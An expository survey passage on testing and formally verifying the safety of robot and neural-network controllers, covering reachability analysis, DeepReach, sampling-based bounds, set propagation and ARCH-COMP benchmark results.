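For the humanoid's arm, Weng and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 mm, c = 0.05 and r = 0.9, which gives intervals 0.19 mm wide. Rounding can move a result by up to half an interval, so the error limit grows from 0.1 to 0.195 mm. Each trial took about 600 samples, and 196 of 200 trials gave the same result as the first. Rounding also loses detail. This limit is more than eleven times the UR10e industrial arm's average displacement of 0.017 mm, so testing that arm would need a much finer grid and more samples.

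The method worked well here, but the theorem behind it doesn't hold. If the true value lies on the border between two intervals, the results of two accurate tests can fall on opposite sides about half the time, whatever γ the testers choose. The proof avoids this case by placing the grid at random, although the theorem allows any fixed grid. The proof also contains an arithmetic error. For estimates spread evenly within 0.1 mm of the truth, its integral gives a 65% chance of two estimates landing in the same interval, not the 99.7% that the formula requires. The humanoid's results probably agreed so often because averages of 600 samples lie much closer together than 0.1 mm and no border happened to fall between them.

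For the driving test, the rounded estimates agreed in 95 of 100 pairs and needed about 80 times fewer simulations than the original trials did on average. They were also close to a reference value from a very large simulation of ordinary traffic. This comparison is important because estimates can agree without being accurate. Weng and colleagues observe that a test is perfectly repeatable if it always gives the same number regardless of the robot.

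Rounding can also make a difference look clearer than it is. A learned walking controller for the G1 had a tracking error, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.47 in all 40 simulated trials and 0.39 in two real-world trials a week apart. Weng and colleagues call this a clear discrepancy between simulation and reality. But the rounding intervals were 0.076 wide, so 0.39 and 0.47 are neighbouring values, and the averages before rounding could have been almost equal or nearly 0.15 apart.

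The cells of a safe set have a similar effect. In the speed-change tests, each cell extended 0.2 m/s either side of its centre, so two searches could place a boundary a few hundredths of a metre per second apart and still produce identical sets.

### Large simulations and known answers

A very large number of random runs can give an accurate failure rate, which a tester can compare with the size of an estimated safe set. If every start outside the set fails and every start inside it succeeds, the overall failure rate is

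1 − (size of the safe set) / (size of the whole range without failure states)

For the two mobile robots, Weng and colleagues estimated a safe set from an average of 5,250 runs, and its size implied a collision rate of 1.078%. A separate simulation of 50,000 random runs gave a rate of 1.089%.

The two rates agree well, though partly by luck. With 50,000 runs, the sampling error is about 0.09 percentage points, so any value from 1.00% to 1.18% would have matched. The comparison also checks only the total. If the search had wrongly included some dangerous states and wrongly excluded the same number of safe ones, the implied rate would have matched just as well. The formula also fails for starting states that lead to a fall only some of the time. The state from which the legged robot fell in 3 of 10 attempts adds an average of 0.3 failures each time it comes up in the random runs, but it counts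 as a whole state in the excluded region.

To check where the boundary lies, a tester needs a system whose safe set is known from theory. The controller of these mobile robots defines its safe set with a control barrier function, which is at least zero in the states considered safe. The controller chooses accelerations that keep this function from becoming negative, so in theory two robots that start in the safe set never collide.

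The estimated set matched the theoretical one where the robots were heading in nearly opposite directions, but was smaller where they were heading towards each other. Weng and colleagues explain that the theory assumes continuous corrections, while the program corrected only every 0.1 seconds. If two robots approach each other, each moving at 1 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 0.2 metres between corrections, so they need a larger gap. The theoretical set was therefore correct for an idealised controller but too large for the tested one.

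If a system has only a few variables and a known model, a computer can solve for its safe set on a fine grid. A tester can then run the search without using the model and count both kinds of error, as in the lean example. A good result shows that the program works and that the cells were fine enough for that system. It is much weaker evidence about a humanoid, which has dozens of variables and irregular patterns of failure that a coarse grid can miss.

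### Push tests that other laboratories can repeat

Safe sets estimated in simulation also need checking on real robots, and laboratories can compare their results only if they apply the same disturbance. Researchers have often pushed robots by hand, kicked them or hit them with hockey sticks. Weng and colleagues instead hit Digit with a compressed-air ram of a type already used in vehicle-safety research. At a given air pressure, the ram's speed was repeatable to within 0.1 m/s across speeds from 1.5 to 4.4 m/s.

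They recommend describing an impact by the ram's momentum (mass times speed) rather than its force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on how the robot's controller responds, so two robots hit in the same way can experience different forces. The best of their three controllers for Digit withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as a straight punch from an Olympic boxer.

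In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) built a cheaper device, in which a hanging weight pulls on a rope attached to the robot and magnets release the rope after a set time. They pulled a standing Digit robot with forces from 79 to 214 newtons for 200 to 500 milliseconds, up to five times per setting. With one learned controller, Digit stayed standing under some strong sideways pulls but fell under weaker ones. After they retrained that controller with simulated pushes closer to those in the test, Digit stayed standing under every pull, including an additional one of 258 newtons in each direction.

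The retraining shows that repeatable tests can help designers find and fix a weakness. The perfect score is weaker evidence of safety, because the designers had tuned the training to the test. Five successes in five trials also rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%.

The two devices can't be compared by momentum alone. A pull of 258 newtons for half a second delivers 129 kg·m/s, nearly five times the strongest impact that Digit withstood from the ram. The controllers were different, and a half-second pull gives a robot time to take a step, whereas a ram strikes almost instantly. Laboratories that want to combine their results would also have to agree on the duration, height and point of contact.

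Searching for a whole safe set on hardware would also involve many falls. The simulated searches for Digit-HZDRL averaged 116 falls or failed starts. On the real Digit, Weng and colleagues stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row, and van Marum and colleagues stopped testing a setting after one fall. Even so, an experiment damaged van Marum's robot before the team finished measuring the retrained controller.

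## Computing a safe set from a model with value functions

A designer who has a mathematical model of a robot can calculate a safe set without making the robot fall. One widely used method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives each state a value that measures how close the system will come to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The states with a positive value form the safe set. Most papers instead describe the remaining states, from which no control strategy can guarantee that the system avoids failure, and call them the backward reachable tube.

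### The equation

The calculation starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive when state s is outside the failure set and zero or negative when s is inside it. For three cars that must stay more than 0.25 units apart, ℓ(s) is the smallest distance between any two of them, minus 0.25. The value V(s, t) is the smallest margin from time t to the horizon T, under the best control and the worst disturbance. If V is 0.4, the controller can keep the margin at 0.4 or more under any disturbance.

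The value satisfies an equation named after William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi, who developed its original form for mechanics:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over ω of ∇V · f(s, u, ω), ℓ(s) − V } = 0

with V(s, T) = ℓ(s). Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the controller's output u appears separately from the disturbance ω.

- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which the value changes because time passes. It is never negative, because less remaining time means fewer chances to fail.
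- ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes because the state moves. ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable. The controller picks u to make this term as large as possible, and the disturbance picks ω to make it as small as possible.
- ℓ(s) − V compares the present margin with the smallest one still to come. It can't be negative, because the present moment counts too.

The outer "min" requires that neither expression be negative and that at least one be zero. If the closest approach to failure is still to come, the value stays constant along the best play, so the first expression is zero. If the closest approach is happening now, V equals ℓ(s), so the second expression is zero.

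The order of "max" and "min" gives the disturbance an advantage. The disturbance may react to the controller's current action but not to its future ones (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*). The solution also provides a controller, which at each moment applies the u that achieves the maximum.

### Three backward steps by hand

When time advances in steps, the equation becomes a recursion that a person can work through on paper. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use it in this form. With k steps remaining,

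V_k(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over u of min over ω of V_(k−1)(next state) )

and V_0(s) = ℓ(s).

Suppose a robot's lean x is a whole number, and the robot falls when the lean reaches 4 in either direction. At each step the lean doubles, the controller corrects it by up to 2, and a push changes it by up to 1:

x(t+1) = 2·x(t) + u(t) + ω(t)

The margin is 4 − |x| while the robot is upright and 0 once it has fallen, and a fallen robot stays down. A lean to the left has the same value as an equal lean to the right.

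| Steps remaining | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 2 with one step remaining, doubling gives 4, the full correction brings that down to 2, and the push can move it to 1, 2 or 3. The worst of these is 3, which has a margin of 1, so the value is 1. With two steps remaining, the push can again move the robot to 3, but from there another push makes it fall, so the value drops to 0.

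The last two rows are identical, so every further row will be the same. The states −1, 0 and 1 are therefore safe for all time. If the values were still changing, a positive value would guarantee safety only up to the horizon.

### The largest safe set and a controller's own

The calculation finds the largest set that some controller could keep safe, but it doesn't show which states a particular neural network would keep safe. Suppose a learned controller makes the full correction at leans of 2 and 3 but does nothing at 0 and 1. From 0, a push moves the robot to 1. The lean then doubles to 2, and a second push takes it to 3. A third push makes the robot fall despite the full correction. This controller's safe set is empty, even though a better controller could keep the robot upright from three states.

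To compute a given controller's own safe set, the designer replaces the maximum over u with that controller's output. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) points out that the resulting value, J, can never exceed V, because V is the value achieved by the best possible controller.

Testing a controller measures only that controller's safe set. A fall from a lean of 1 refutes the claim that this network is safe there, but another controller might still be safe from the same state. A manufacturer can't defend a network by showing that V is positive at the state where it failed, because a positive V means only that some controller could have avoided the fall. Chou and colleagues used the largest safe set in this way to look for failures they could blame on a controller.

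In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) simulated one aircraft evading another, starting from states that a grid calculation had found safe. When the evader relied on a learned approximation of the value function V, it still collided with the pursuer in 7.8% of runs.

A filter based on V can let an existing controller act freely until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, and then override it with the best control. In the lean example, overriding the network at leans of 1 would make all three states safe. Borquez and colleagues prove that, if the value function is correct, such a filter also works for systems whose state jumps, such as a walking robot when its foot lands.

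### What a grid costs

The standard way to solve the equation is to store V at every point of a grid and work backwards in time, as in the lean example. With 101 points per variable and four bytes per value, a single copy of V needs:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4.1 megabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |
| 9 | 1.09 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 million terabytes |

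A coarser grid helps with six variables but not with nine. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold one copy of V with 44 points per variable for a six-variable system, but only 12 points per variable for a nine-variable system. If one variable is a car's heading, 12 points are 30 degrees apart.

*OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that handles up to six variables, which the paper calls the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. An older toolbox stopped at four because it stored every intermediate quantity as another full-sized array, whereas OptimizedDP computes each grid point's new value directly.

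Newer hardware has greatly increased the speed of these computations, but has done much less to increase the number of variables they can handle. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a three-variable aircraft problem with 51 points per variable in 9 milliseconds on one graphics card. A robot could therefore recalculate its safe set while moving, for instance when the wind changes. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 220 milliseconds with 51, which is too slow for many control loops. They acknowledge that the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

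A change of variables sometimes gets around the limit. Two aircraft have six variables between them, but a collision depends only on their relative position and heading, so Givens and colleagues could solve the problem on a three-variable grid. A humanoid with dozens of interacting variables cannot be simplified this way.

A grid solution is also approximate. Its error shrinks with the grid spacing, but at any finite spacing the boundary of the safe set is slightly wrong. On their four-variable problems, Weekly and Bayen report that their program and a standard one differed by about 0.35 at the same resolution, although the values spanned only about 2.6. A designer who wants a proof therefore has to bound the grid error and leave out of the safe set any state whose value is smaller than that bound.

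### DeepReach

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach in 2021 to avoid the grid. It represents V by a neural network that maps a state and a time to a value. Givens and colleagues use a network with three layers of 512 units. It has fewer than a million weights, so it fits in under 4 megabytes even for nine variables.

Training needs no examples of correct values, because the equation itself supplies the target. The program draws random states and times, computes the slopes of the network's output there, and substitutes them into the left-hand side of the equation. An exact solution would give zero. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) writes the quantity that training reduces as

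average of (left-hand side)² + λ · average of (V(s, T) − ℓ(s))²

where λ sets the weight of the condition at the horizon. Later versions, such as the one in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), drop the second term by defining V(s, t) as ℓ(s) + (T − t)·N(s, t), where N is the network's output. At the horizon this equals ℓ(s) whatever the network does. Training starts near the horizon, where the answer is known, and gradually extends to earlier times.

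The result is no longer a proof, because training checks the equation only at sampled points and rarely brings the error to exactly zero even there. The learned value can be either too high or too low. On the six-variable aircraft problem, Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's value was above the true one, and so too optimistic, in about half of all states. DeepReach classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

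Training can also go badly wrong. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepReach on a model of a drone moving vertically, and the network labelled nearly every state safe. In simulation, 81% of the runs that started from states labelled safe ended in failure.

ConDR, a method from Givens and colleagues, makes most of the errors fall on the cautious side. It penalises the network unless the relevant inequality holds with room to spare, and its formula for V keeps the value from exceeding the present margin. On the six-variable problem, the learned value was at or below the true one in 99% of states, and the share of unsafe states classified as safe fell to 0.06%.

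They also prove that if the error in the optimistic direction is at most δ everywhere, the learned value is too high by at most δ·T, so every state with a learned value above δ·T is safe. But they estimate δ from 200,000 random points, which shows with 99.9% confidence only that the error stays below δ at 99% of points. A large error in the remaining 1% could still affect values elsewhere, because the value of each state depends on the states that the system can reach from it. They acknowledge that the set of states with learned values above δ·T is not formally certified as safe.

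### Checking the learned set with simulated runs

Lin and Bansal test the controller in simulation instead of using the equation. Their candidate set contains all states whose learned value is at least a chosen threshold. They draw random starting states from this set, simulate DeepReach's controller from each one, and count the failures. The binomial bound then gives an upper limit on the share of the set from which the controller fails.

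The main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer. Each car has two position variables and a heading. Of 3,684,118 simulated starts, 731 ended in a collision, or 0.020%. When β, the chance that the conclusion is wrong, is set at 10⁻¹⁶, the upper bound on the unsafe share of the set is 0.026%, so at least 99.974% of the set is safe.

Such a small β requires only about five times as many failure-free runs as β = 0.001. It also lets the designer compare as many as a million thresholds, fixed in advance, with at most a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that any of the bounds is wrong.

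Lin and Bansal's earlier method accepted only sets with no observed failures. One badly misjudged state could then raise the threshold and remove many good states. For the three cars, that method assured 99.999% safety for 56% of the state space. Accepting 99.974% safety raised the share to 81%.

They describe this as a small decrease in safety, but it allows 26 times as many failures. The failures are concentrated in the newly added region, since the smaller set had none in its sample. If the starts were spread evenly, about 1.1 million lay in the added region, and roughly 0.06% of those failed. An operator could reasonably accept that rate, but should know that the risk is higher near the edge.

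The method can also show that a learned set is useless as it stands. Lin and Bansal trained DeepReach on a six-variable rocket that has to reach a landing zone without entering no-go zones. No threshold gave a set with 99.99% safety. They then simulated the controller from many states, recorded how each run ended, and retrained the network to predict those results. They weighted overly optimistic errors a thousand times as heavily as overly cautious ones, because optimistic errors are more dangerous. With the retrained network, they could assure 19% of the state space at the 99.99% level.

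The retrained network predicted more accurately where the controller succeeds, but the rocket was no safer because the controller still came from the original network. Retraining replaced an estimate of V, the best possible value, with an estimate of J, the value this controller achieves. Lin and Bansal state their guarantee in terms of V, as a limit on the share of states from which no controller could avoid failure. Their proof establishes the same limit on the share of states from which their own controller fails, which is more useful.

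### Conformal prediction gives the same bound

Lin and Bansal derive their limit in two ways, from scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation solves a design problem using randomly sampled cases, sometimes after discarding a few of the worst. Conformal prediction is a machine-learning method for attaching error rates to a model's predictions.

Suppose a designer runs 99 simulations from random starts and records the smallest margin in each. The four worst runs have margins below 0.3, and the fifth worst has exactly 0.3. Conformal prediction is based on where a hundredth run would rank among all 100. If all 100 runs are drawn in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the probability that its margin is below 0.3 is at most 5%.

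With scenario optimisation, the designer would discard the four worst runs and find the largest margin that all the others meet, which is again 0.3. For a problem with one unknown, the theory gives an average violation probability of at most (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), which is also 5%.

These figures average over all the sets of 99 runs the designer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, both methods lead to the binomial formula, which gives a limit of about 9% with 95% confidence. Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods agree in general, because split conformal prediction, the version that keeps separate data for setting the threshold, is a scenario problem with one unknown and some discarded samples.

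*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) also proves a link in the other direction, deriving a known scenario bound from conformal prediction. A follow-up with nearly the same title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends this to discarded samples and describes that contribution as mainly interpretive rather than a stronger result. A designer who applies both methods to the same runs therefore has only one piece of evidence.

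Weng and colleagues use the same bound for robots without a model, apart from the allowance for failures. The designer can calculate a safe set from a model with three variables, up to the grid error, but with nine variables the calculation gives only a candidate. The designer then has to validate the candidate by counting failures in simulated runs, which has the usual limits of such a test.

A simulator still has advantages, because the designer can start runs in any state and do millions of them. Lin and Bansal's models also contain no random disturbance, so a single run shows whether a starting state is safe in the model. These runs can't show whether the real machine behaves like the model.

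### Larger systems

Recent methods handle systems with more variables, but they still rely on sampling to show that the sets are safe. Feng and colleagues trained a network for a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate, and checked it with Lin and Bansal's method, allowing 1% of starts to fail. The network labelled 3.73% of the state space safe, and the check confirmed 3.65%. A reinforcement learning method labelled 68% safe, but the check confirmed none of it. The confirmed share for Feng and colleagues' network is small mainly because gravity makes the quadrotor break its vertical speed limit from most random starts. Their controller succeeded from only 4.8% of all starts.

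For systems with 40 or 80 variables, researchers usually test on a problem in which one variable influences all the others. This problem splits into small parts with a known solution, so it is a good check on the software, but it is much easier to solve than a problem involving a humanoid with the same number of variables.

Even there, a method can score well overall and still get the boundary wrong. On the 40-variable version, Lee and colleagues examined a variant of DeepReach that also learns from simulated control sequences, and found that only 0.25% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. But when they compared its boundary with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices, 72 had the wrong number of boundary curves, and 9 had no boundary at all. Their own method got the number wrong on 27 slices, although a larger share of the states it classified as safe (3%) were unsafe. The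 slices make up a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so tests from random starting states would almost never reveal these errors. But if an operator keeps most variables fixed, the system could stay on one such slice for long periods.

### Worst-case disturbances

Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) includes them by training DeepReach on simulated contests between the controller and an opponent. The opponent takes the most harmful action according to the network's current estimates while the program searches for good replies, and then the roles are reversed. In simulations of a 13-variable quadrotor avoiding a pillar in wind, 98.9% of 100,000 runs were safe, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, a method that trains a controller and an opponent together by reinforcement learning. Teoh and colleagues also applied their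 method to a pair of real drones with 20 variables in total.

A grid solution was available for comparison on a six-variable game in which one robot chases another. The true unsafe set filled 7.51% of the region examined, and MADR's filled 7.82%. Plain DeepReach's filled 4.60%, so it missed at least 39% of the unsafe states, and ISAACS's filled 0.37%, so it missed at least 95%. Yet the reported overlaps with the true solution were 0.969 for DeepReach and 0.928 for ISAACS. These figures match the overlap of the safe regions, which are so large that a method can miss nearly every unsafe state and still score well.

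The same game shows why sampling is weaker evidence when there is an opponent. Teoh and colleagues started 100 runs just inside the grid solution's safe set. A pursuer that followed the grid solution caught the MADR evader in 17 of them, but one that followed DeepReach caught it in only 1. A designer who had only the DeepReach pursuer would have measured a failure rate of 1% instead of 17%.

Even the evader that followed the grid solution was caught 10 times, although all the starts were supposedly safe, probably because the grid's boundary was slightly wrong.

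The binomial bound still holds in such a test, but it covers only the simulated opponent. In high dimensions nobody can compute the worst opponent exactly, because that would require the true value function. Teoh and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

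## Proving a neural-network controller safe by propagating sets

Computing the value function on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six variables. A designer who only wants to check one controller over a limited time can often avoid the grid. The designer begins with the whole set of initial states and computes, step by step, a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. If that region never touches the failure set, no run from those initial states fails within that time.

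Each step has three parts:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a box with a lowest and highest value for each variable.
2. Bound the network's output over that shape.
3. Put the shape and the output bounds through the equations of motion, which gives a shape that contains all the next states.

The result is an over-approximation: it contains every reachable state, and usually some unreachable ones too.

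### Two steps by hand

Suppose a robot falls when its lean x exceeds 2 in either direction. Its controller is a network with a single ReLU unit, a common building block that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

u(t) = −0.5·max(0, x(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

A positive lean halves at each step, and a negative lean does not change. If the lean starts between 0 and 1, the true states lie between 0 and 0.5 after one step and between 0 and 0.25 after two.

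Interval arithmetic instead tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. In the first step, x is between 0 and 1, so max(0, x) is too, and u is between −0.5 and 0. Adding the lowest values of x and u gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and adding the highest gives 1 + 0 = 1.

In the second step, x is between −0.5 and 1. The ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so u is again between −0.5 and 0, and x + u is between −1 and 1.

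| Steps | True states | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.03 | −2.5 to 1 |

After two steps the true set has shrunk to a quarter of its original width, while the enclosure has doubled in width. The error arises because the lower bound of −0.5 combines a lean of 0 with a correction that the controller makes only at a lean of 1. By the fifth step the enclosure extends into the failure set, although no run from these starts goes below zero.

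### Keeping the enclosure small

Better shapes represent how quantities depend on each other. One is the zonotope, which *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines as the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1.

For starts between 0 and 1, x = 0.5 + 0.5β. No start is negative, so the ReLU unit changes nothing and u = −0.25 − 0.25β. The sum x + u is 0.25 + 0.25β, which runs from 0 to 0.5, the same range as the true set. Because the lean and the correction share the same β, the calculation never pairs a small lean with a large correction.

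If the starts lie on both sides of zero, the ReLU unit bends the line and a zonotope can't follow it exactly. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) always lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. With x = β, the program can therefore replace it with 0.5β + 0.25 + 0.25γ, where γ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The next state is then

0.75β − 0.125 − 0.125γ

which runs from −1 to 0.75. The true set runs from −1 to 0.5, and plain intervals would give −1.5 to 1.

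Splitting the range of starts at zero removes the remaining error. The unit outputs zero from −1 to 0 and outputs its input unchanged from 0 to 1, so the result for each half is exact. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of variables grows, since cutting each of twelve variables in half produces 4,096 boxes.

Real machines also move between controller updates, so a program has to enclose their whole path. Several programs do this with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial approximation of the motion plus an interval that bounds the error. Each step starts from the previous enclosure, including states the machine can't reach, so errors tend to build up over a long run.

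### Verified, falsified or unknown

A program that propagates sets can return three results. "Verified" means the enclosure meets the requirement throughout the horizon, so every run from the starting set does too. "Falsified" means the program found a run that breaks the requirement. Simulations contain small numerical errors, so a rigorous program also encloses that run to confirm that the failure is real.

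"Unknown" means that the enclosure overlaps the failure set but the program found no failing run. The overlap may contain only states that the system can't reach. With plain intervals, the one-unit robot gets this result after five steps, although it is safe. An unsafe robot could get the same result if the starting states that lead to failure were hard to find. The result therefore reflects the limits of the calculation, and a different program may well determine whether the robot is safe.

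A "verified" result holds only up to the horizon, unless the enclosure at some controller update lies entirely inside the starting set. The same argument then applies again from that update onward, so the result holds indefinitely.

### Neural-network controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026

Besides the falsification contest, the ARCH-COMP competition has a category for proving properties of systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its 12 benchmarks, which four tools attempted on the same hardware. The tools had the equations of motion and every network weight. Horizons ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and most starting boxes were small. For example, a simulated car started with its speed known to within 0.2 and its position to within 1.

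The networks were small too, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and six outputs that the plant used directly. The walking controller of Tiangong 3.0 has 23 outputs.

One of the tools, CORA, mostly uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved shapes. Its table lists 23 cases, with some benchmarks appearing in several versions. CORA verified 14 cases (one of them only for a reduced starting box), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. The falsified cases took 0.03 to 7 seconds, and the verified ones took 0.1 to 412 seconds.

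These times make falsification look easier than it is. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none of them fails, so a falsified case can end early, while the time for a verified case includes both the simulations and the proof. In addition, five of the seven falsified cases come from one small benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advances in steps of one second. On that benchmark, CORA took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds to falsify a case and 0.12 to 0.22 seconds to verify one. The other two falsified cases took 5.6 and 6.8 seconds, longer than about half of the verified ones.

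The table compares some of the results from all four tools, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Case | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance | verified (3.2) | verified (2.9) | verified (0.1) | verified (0.5) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown (5.6) | verified (67) | – | verified (825) |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified (5.6) | falsified (1.2) | – | falsified (0.4) |
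| Quadrotor | verified (33) | verified (3,466) | – | unknown (9.5) |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown (95) | – | – | unknown (7.5) |

The double pendulum confirms that an "unknown" result gives no information about the system. CORA could not reach a verdict on the "less robust" controller, but CROWN-Reach verified it after splitting the starting box into 225 parts, and JuliaReach did so with 72. The controllers' names do not indicate how verification will turn out, partly because the "more robust" controller had to meet a stricter limit on the pendulum's angles and speeds.

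JuliaReach falsified both the double pendulum and a simulated aeroplane simply by setting every starting variable to its highest value.

The quadrotor has 12 variables and starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4. Over a five-second horizon, its controller has to bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there. CORA verified this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after making the range of each of the six uncertain variables a hundred times narrower, so the box it verified has a trillionth of the original volume.

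The other six variables, the quadrotor's angles and rates of rotation, all start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a start with even a slight tilt or rotation. The quadrotor also ends well above its starting box, so the five-second argument can't simply be repeated to cover a longer flight.

The spacecraft in the docking benchmark has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from its target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the speed requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The box of starting states probably also contributes. In one corner, the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation crosses the limit. With the range of starting speeds halved, JuliaReach verified the requirement in 7 seconds.

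In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole, and three of the four state variables must stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the program has to propagate its enclosure through the network 500 times. No tool verified the whole box of starting states. CORA took 227 seconds to verify a smaller box, with each side cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

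Progress since the previous year has mostly been in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a fifth tool. The four returning tools settled essentially the same cases as before, though JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### What a verified case covers

Two tools can return different results because they analysed slightly different systems. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output between readings. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles within half a second and stays there until the end of the first second. immrax, which can only analyse a controller that reacts continuously, found a run that misses the deadline. Both results can be right because holding the output between readings changes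 the pendulum's motion.

Sasaki and colleagues report conflicting results for immrax on a benchmark on controlling the orientation of a rigid body. They mark the case as falsified in their table but write in the text that immrax verified it.

How the tools treat disturbances matters just as much. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and most advisories allow the pilot to choose among several accelerations. The requirement covers every choice, but the tools simplified it by assuming that the pilot always takes either the middle acceleration or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest to the other. For one starting climb rate, CORA verified the system with the middle acceleration and falsified it with the worst one. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that the system is safe for every acceleration the pilot might choose.

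A similar gap affects the unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car whose acceleration has a small unknown error. JuliaReach's proof assumes that this error stays constant during a run. A robust safety claim would also have to cover errors that change during the run.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The controller can matter more than the choice of tool. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained for robustness.

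| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 412 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 135 s | verified in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | verified in 33 s |

CORA had to split the starting box repeatedly for the standard controller. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

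The robust controller comes from set-based training, which computes an enclosure of the network's outputs for a whole set of nearby states and uses it to adjust the weights. Ordinary training computes the output for one state at a time. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) explains how set-based training can make the enclosures smaller. A zonotope's exact volume takes too long to compute, so the training program measures the zonotope's size by the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. In the one-unit example with starts from −1 to 1, the controller's output is −0.125 − 0.25β − 0.125γ, so its size is √(0.25² + 0.125²), or about 0.28.

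A controller could make this number zero by giving the same output in every state, so training also has to reward good control. The two goals can conflict, since a controller that must react sharply to small differences in state will have large output sets.

A more common approach is to train on adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered states chosen to make the controller perform badly. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this improved the controllers only against the kind of attack used in training. An enclosure covers all the states in the set, so it doesn't depend on how an attacker chooses among them.

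The competition tested only one pair of navigation controllers, so CORA's 180-fold speed-up is not a general estimate. Both controllers met the requirement, so the results do not show that the robust one is safer in this task. However, a designer can prove the robust controller's safety quickly, which leaves time to check larger starting boxes or longer horizons.

### Why it is easier to confirm a failure

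Even a single use of a ReLU network can be hard to check. *Reluplex* (2017) states that deciding whether some input in a permitted region gives an output in a forbidden one is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verification program fixes which units do which, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly determine whether that pattern allows a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. A tester can confirm a failure by running the network once on one bad input, but a program has to rule out every pattern to confirm safety, and no one knows a shortcut that always works.

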